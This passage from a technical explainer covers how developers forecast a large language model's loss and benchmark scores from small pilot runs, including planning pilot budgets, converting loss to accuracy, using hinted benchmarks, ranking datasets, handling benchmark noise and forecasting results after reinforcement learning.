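But the forecast depends heavily on that one run. If its loss is 1% too high, the forecast is about 2.1% too high. The developer should therefore predict that run's loss from the other runs before training it. Seed noise alone would give this prediction an error with a standard deviation of about 0.4%, so a miss of more than 0.8% suggests poor settings or the wrong formula. The developer would then check the settings and refit without the 17-million-parameter models.

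### A plan for a large budget

With 10% of the target's compute, or 410 units, the developer can train much larger pilots and find out whether 20 tokens per parameter is the right choice.

| Parameters | Runs to find settings | Final runs, ratio 20 | Final runs, ratio 400 | Compute (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 256 | 8 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 34 million | 64 | 8 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 67 million | 16 | 8 | 2 | 16.0 |
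| 134 million | 4 | 8 | 1 | 32.0 |
| 268 million | – | 2 | – | 8.0 |
| 537 million | – | 1 | – | 16.0 |
| 1.07 billion | – | 1 | – | 64.0 |
| 2.15 billion | – | 1 | – | 256.0 |
| Total | 340 | 37 | 15 | 408.1 |

The runs at 400 tokens per parameter take 9% of the budget. They use small models because each run takes 20 times as much compute as training a model of the same size at the usual ratio. They also need a lower learning rate, since the best rate falls as the number of tokens grows.

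For a target at the usual ratio, the standard deviation from seed noise is now 1.2σ, or 0.3% of the loss. Running the small plan ten times would reduce it to 0.9σ, but the difference is less than 0.1% of the loss, and the scale-up factor would still be 16 instead of 4. Ajroldi's group found that an unsuitable formula caused a 0.8% error in predicting a model less than twice the size of the largest pilot, so reducing the scale-up factor helps more here than reducing the noise further.

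The 2.15-billion-parameter run uses 63% of the budget, so the developer should leave it until last and first use the 1.07-billion-parameter run as a test. If the smaller models predict that run well, the developer can forecast the 2.15-billion-parameter model's loss, train it, and add the result to the fit. An error of more than about 0.7% would again be hard to attribute to seed noise. If the test at 1.07 billion fails, the remaining 256 units are enough for four more runs at that size with different settings, which should show whether the problem is the tuning or the formula.

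## Predicting benchmark scores instead of loss

Loss is convenient to forecast, but a developer usually wants to know what the target model will be able to do, such as solve maths problems or write working code. Benchmarks measure this with sets of questions that a model gets either right or wrong. A benchmark score can stay flat as models get larger, even while loss falls steadily, and then rise quickly. Small pilot runs are therefore much less informative about benchmark scores than about loss.

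The Delphi models' accuracy, for example, stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, according to marin-community, even though the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. All the pilot runs used to forecast Delphi's loss fall below that threshold.

The flat stretch lasts longer on harder benchmarks. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths word problems. Every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest, trained with 10²³, scored 25.9%.

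### Why more small runs don't help near chance

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the model must get every token right, and each token has the same independent probability of being correct.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |

More than half of the fall in loss happens before the score reaches 2%. Multiple-choice scores can also stay flat while a model improves. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 25% gets no credit if it still gives a wrong answer 30%.

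We can describe scores on such a benchmark with a floor F, which small models reach by luck or by answering a few easy questions, and a curve that rises above the floor at some larger scale. If all the pilot models score at the floor, we can estimate only F from their results. Training 20 models at each size would let us estimate F very precisely, but any curve that starts to rise only beyond the largest pilot size would still fit equally well.

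Larger pilots don't help either unless they are past the threshold. When van Adrichem's group fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to Delphi's GSM8K scores up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the forecast for the largest model was 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low when they included models up to 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of the target's compute. Fitting only the three smallest compute budgets gave a forecast that was too high.

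### Forecasting a smooth measure first

Developers usually predict a smooth measure first, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then convert that prediction into accuracy.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted benchmark scores from 16 pilot runs, called a ladder. They trained models of 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The ladder used 3.2% of the smaller target's compute and 1.3% of the larger one's, or just under 1% of the two combined. The smaller target used about 83 times as much compute as the largest pilot run, and the larger target about 202 times as much.

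The smooth measure was the loss on the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. Counting bytes instead of tokens makes models with different vocabularies easier to compare. For each benchmark, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann equation to the final losses of the 16 runs. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert this loss, L, into accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

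For a multiple-choice benchmark, b is roughly the score from guessing. L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is.

To convert loss to accuracy, Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 checkpoints, most of them from unfinished runs, and discarded the noisy first 10% of each run. The missing learning-rate decay matters less here than in a fit of the Hoffmann equation, because it raises a checkpoint's loss but also lowers its accuracy, so the pair can still lie on the right curve. They found that unfinished and finished models did tend to lie on the same curve.

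The errors, in percentage points, varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Error, 7B target | Error, 13B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic and professional knowledge | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations of a text | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
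| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | school science, easier questions | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science, harder questions | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Both steps contributed to these errors. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss was off by 5.2% on average. The conversion from loss to accuracy was off by 3.7% even when it used the actual loss. On the two ARC benchmarks, the predicted loss was too high and the conversion gave too low an accuracy, so the errors added up. On Social IQa they partly cancelled, so the method appears more accurate there than it was.

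The good MMLU result also depends on the question format. Bhagia and colleagues scored each model on which answer text it gave the highest probability. MMLU can also be run by listing the options and asking for a letter, but they note that models can't answer in this format until they have several billion parameters. The ladder models, which stop at 1.3 billion, would therefore have scored at chance. Bhagia and colleagues also left out two benchmarks on which the ladder models' scores didn't improve steadily with scale.

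Training fewer ladder models with less compute tended to make the forecasts worse, so the 16 runs were not excessive for these targets.

Delphi's developers forecast MMLU, HumanEval (a set of Python programming problems) and GSM8K scores in two steps. Because their small models all scored near chance, they fitted the second step, the conversion to accuracy, on models from other developers. The idea comes from *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which proposes that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general abilities, but that models with the same abilities get similar benchmark scores whatever their family.

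Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this procedure on GSM8K. When they fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models alone, the predicted accuracy stayed near zero, which was 16 to 24 points too low. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers gave a good conversion curve. But when they held out several of the larger Delphi models, the first step's predictions of the smooth measure were slightly off, and the accuracy forecasts were still poor.

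A small mistake matters so much because the target is on the steep part of the curve. On a standard S-shaped curve, a shift that moves a score from 1.0% to 1.6% would move one from 25.9% to 36.6%. The method also needs outside models that are already better than the target, which a developer training the strongest model in the world doesn't have.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Another option is to skip the smooth measure. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fitted accuracy Q to training compute C with two constants per benchmark:

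−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice benchmarks, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They estimated the guessing level from ten tiny models that perform at chance, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve. If a model scores 30% at 10²¹ FLOPs and α is 0.2, for example, the predicted scores are:

| Compute (FLOPs) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
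|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 47% | 62% |

Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs with 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 on the science questions in SciQ, 0.7 on ARC-Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula with a bend in it was off by 2.5 points on average.

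They also tried the two-step method on their own data. Its average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, depending on how they converted loss to accuracy, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula in the same test. They attribute the larger error to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second.

This is good evidence that the direct method works over short extrapolations, but the predictions for the OLMo models extrapolated much further, by factors of 83 and 202. A single run at the top of the fitted range takes about 15% of the compute of the largest model predicted, whereas Bhagia's whole ladder took 1.3% of the compute of the larger model it was used to predict.

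The direct method also needs pilots that score clearly above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. On GSM8K, that rule would exclude every Delphi model below 10²² FLOPs. Krajewski and colleagues also report that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by benchmark, so a developer using this method needs some fairly large pilots, however many small ones it runs.

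### Making the benchmark easier

If small models can't answer the questions, the developer can give them help. Van Adrichem's group did this in three ways:

- **Truncation:** put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt.
- **Masking:** show the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- **Logit mixing:** let a stronger model, which has seen the solution, influence each token that the small model writes.

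The hint level H sets how much help the model gets, and at H = 0 the benchmark is unchanged. When half the words of the solution were visible, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7% on GSM8K.

The researchers then fitted a single formula to all the models and all the hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is the floor, while L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits. A given increase in help, H, has the same effect as a fixed increase in C. The developer can therefore use small models with hints to trace the part of the curve that models without hints would reach only at a much larger scale. To forecast the target model's score, the developer enters that model's compute and sets H to zero.

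Using logit mixing and models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's compute, the researchers forecast the largest Delphi model's score to within 3 points. They repeated the forecast with nine sets of pilot runs, and the average error was 3.3 points.

Repeated runs made a large difference. With only one seed for each compute budget, the average error was 10.2 points. With hints, the scores contained information about the target, and averaging over seeds made it easier to see. Extra seeds on the original benchmark would only have measured the floor more precisely. All nine forecasts were for the same benchmark and a single target run, so the errors could be quite different for other benchmarks or target runs.

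A hint is useful only if it helps a better model more than a worse one. Suppose the model instead receives the final answer with probability H. A model that scores a without help then scores H + (1 − H)a, so two models that both score zero without help both score H with it. Van Adrichem's group proved that forecasts using such hints can't improve on forecasts from the original scores.

The method also requires verified worked solutions, and logit mixing needs a capable helper model with the same vocabulary as the pilots.

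### Choosing between options

Developers often use small runs to choose between designs and don't need an exact forecast for any of them. To study this use, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, covering 25 training datasets and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. They measured how often a small experiment correctly picked which of two datasets would give the 1-billion-parameter model a higher average score over three seeds.

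The simplest method was to train a model on each dataset at one small size and rank the datasets by the results. At 150 million parameters, this ranking was correct for about 80% of the pairs of datasets. Each run takes roughly 2% of the compute of a run at the target size.

They also tried eight versions of the two-step scaling law, fitted separately to each dataset's small models. For the same compute, none was a better way to choose datasets than ranking them at a single model size.

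A ranking of datasets based on small models can be right even when every score is far from its value at the target size. If all the small models score 20 points below their larger versions, the order doesn't change. The ranking fails only when noise hides the difference between datasets or when one dataset overtakes another as models grow. A scaling law could predict that change in order, but it also magnifies the noise in each dataset's forecast.

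Conversely, an accurate forecast can be of little use for choosing between datasets. Suppose two datasets differ by 1 point at the target size, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer who picks the dataset with the higher forecast would choose the better one only 64% of the time.

Magnusson and colleagues found that intermediate checkpoints led to decisions as good as those from finished models trained with the same compute. This agrees with Porian's results on choosing a model size.

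Every run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the scaling laws could be based only on compute. A formula with separate terms for model size and data, fitted to runs at several ratios, might have ranked the datasets more accurately. The ranking could also change at another ratio. For example, a small, carefully filtered dataset might give better results in short runs but worse results in longer ones, where the model has to repeat the same text.

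The largest models also had only 1 billion parameters, so the study gives no direct evidence about choices for much larger target models. It does show that a developer comparing datasets at a fixed ratio should try one run per dataset at a single size before training a whole ladder.

### Noisy and unpredictable benchmarks

Benchmark scores are noisier than loss. For Magnusson's 1-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between seeds on most tasks could be up to 2 points for some datasets.

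Scores are also noisier on benchmarks with fewer questions. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error from the choice of questions is 2.2 points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, but only 0.4 on MMLU, which has 14,042. Testing the pilots and the target on the same questions cancels some of this error. Even without that cancellation, the standard error on ARC-Challenge would be only about 1.4 points, which is too small to explain Bhagia's prediction errors of more than 10 points.

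In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues compare a benchmark's signal, or how far apart it places better and worse models, with its noise, or how much scores jump between checkpoints late in a run. Small models led to better decisions on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise, and forecasting errors were smaller on benchmarks with less noise. They recommend averaging scores over several checkpoints, dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, and replacing accuracy with a smooth measure such as bits per byte.

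DataDecide supports the last suggestion. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by the probability of the correct answer, they could predict more than 80% of choices on benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval with 0.01% of the target's compute. Ranking them by ordinary accuracy took far more compute on HellaSwag. Some benchmarks remained hard to predict. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the target-size runs did better than a trivial guess.

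Reducing noise doesn't help if the score follows no simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, scores rose suddenly, fluctuated or fell as models improved. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different validation text, could also change the trend.

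That figure isn't directly comparable to Krajewski's average error of 2 points, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and they excluded low scores from the fits. Those choices are reasonable for a developer who can also make them, but the results don't show that an arbitrary benchmark will be predictable. A developer should therefore test the forecast on a medium-sized model before relying on it.

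A more flexible method is to treat a benchmark score as a time series and train a neural network to predict it. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the network predicts accuracy later in a run from the accuracy so far and the losses on individual tokens. It uses individual losses because the average can hide changes that matter for a benchmark, such as when a model improves on numbers but gets slightly worse at names. The method makes good use of partly trained runs, but it needs many earlier training curves to learn from and may do badly on a curve unlike any of them.

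### What happens after pretraining

All these forecasts describe a model at the end of pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, usually on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems. Much of a current frontier model's ability in maths, programming and long tasks comes from this further training. Krajewski and colleagues warn that it can change the scores and that their formula may need extra terms to account for it.

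A developer can make a separate forecast for reinforcement learning. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), Khatri and colleagues found in 2025 that the early part of a reward curve can predict final accuracy. They described the curve with an S-shaped function of compute, whose upper limit is the score the model would reach with unlimited training.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that short runs can't reliably determine this limit, because the reward has to start levelling off first.

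Shen and colleagues also looked at whether pretraining predicts the result of reinforcement learning. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of chess games, then on examples of reasoning about positions, and finally with rewards for solving chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, performance R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute C used for reinforcement learning:

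R = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the performance at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and B is the gain from using ten times as much compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so the benefits of pretraining increased during reinforcement learning.

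These experiments were small enough for the researchers to run 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also changed with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model as total compute increased. A pilot that copies the target's pretraining but uses a fixed share for reinforcement learning could therefore be misleading.

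Chess has exact rules and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, so it is much simpler than the tasks language models handle. Shen's group found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, where checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model size.

Ordinary benchmarks can be a poor guide to how well a model will perform as a programming agent, editing files and running tests over many steps. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten publicly released base models, which have finished only pretraining, with their fully trained versions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree perfectly, was −0.39 between the base models' HumanEval scores and the final versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In this group,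 base models with higher HumanEval scores tended to have lower final scores, so HumanEval would have been a misleading way to choose among them.

Testing the base models on SWE-bench directly doesn't work either, because they can't operate the tools and score near zero. Yu and colleagues instead took successful attempts by stronger models and found the step at which the program first passed its tests. They showed the base model everything up to that point and tested it in three ways:

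| Test of the base model | Rank correlation with final score |
|---|---|
| Probability it gives to the successful edit | 0.96 |
| Choosing that edit over edits that fail | 0.90 |
| Writing a working edit within 16 attempts | 0.99 |

The method resembles truncation, since the base model receives most of a solution and has to supply the decisive part. It ranks models but doesn't predict their final scores. Ten models are too few to tell which of the three tests is best.

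Hints can also help to predict a value. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied truncation and masking to released model families that had already gone through later training. For one family, they used the two smallest models to predict a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. The true score was 12%. An ordinary curve predicted nearly 100%, while the average of the two hinted forecasts was within 3 points of the true score.

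To use this before training a target, a developer would have to put every pilot through the later stages too. Each pilot would then take more compute, and the forecast would apply only if the target went through the same later training.
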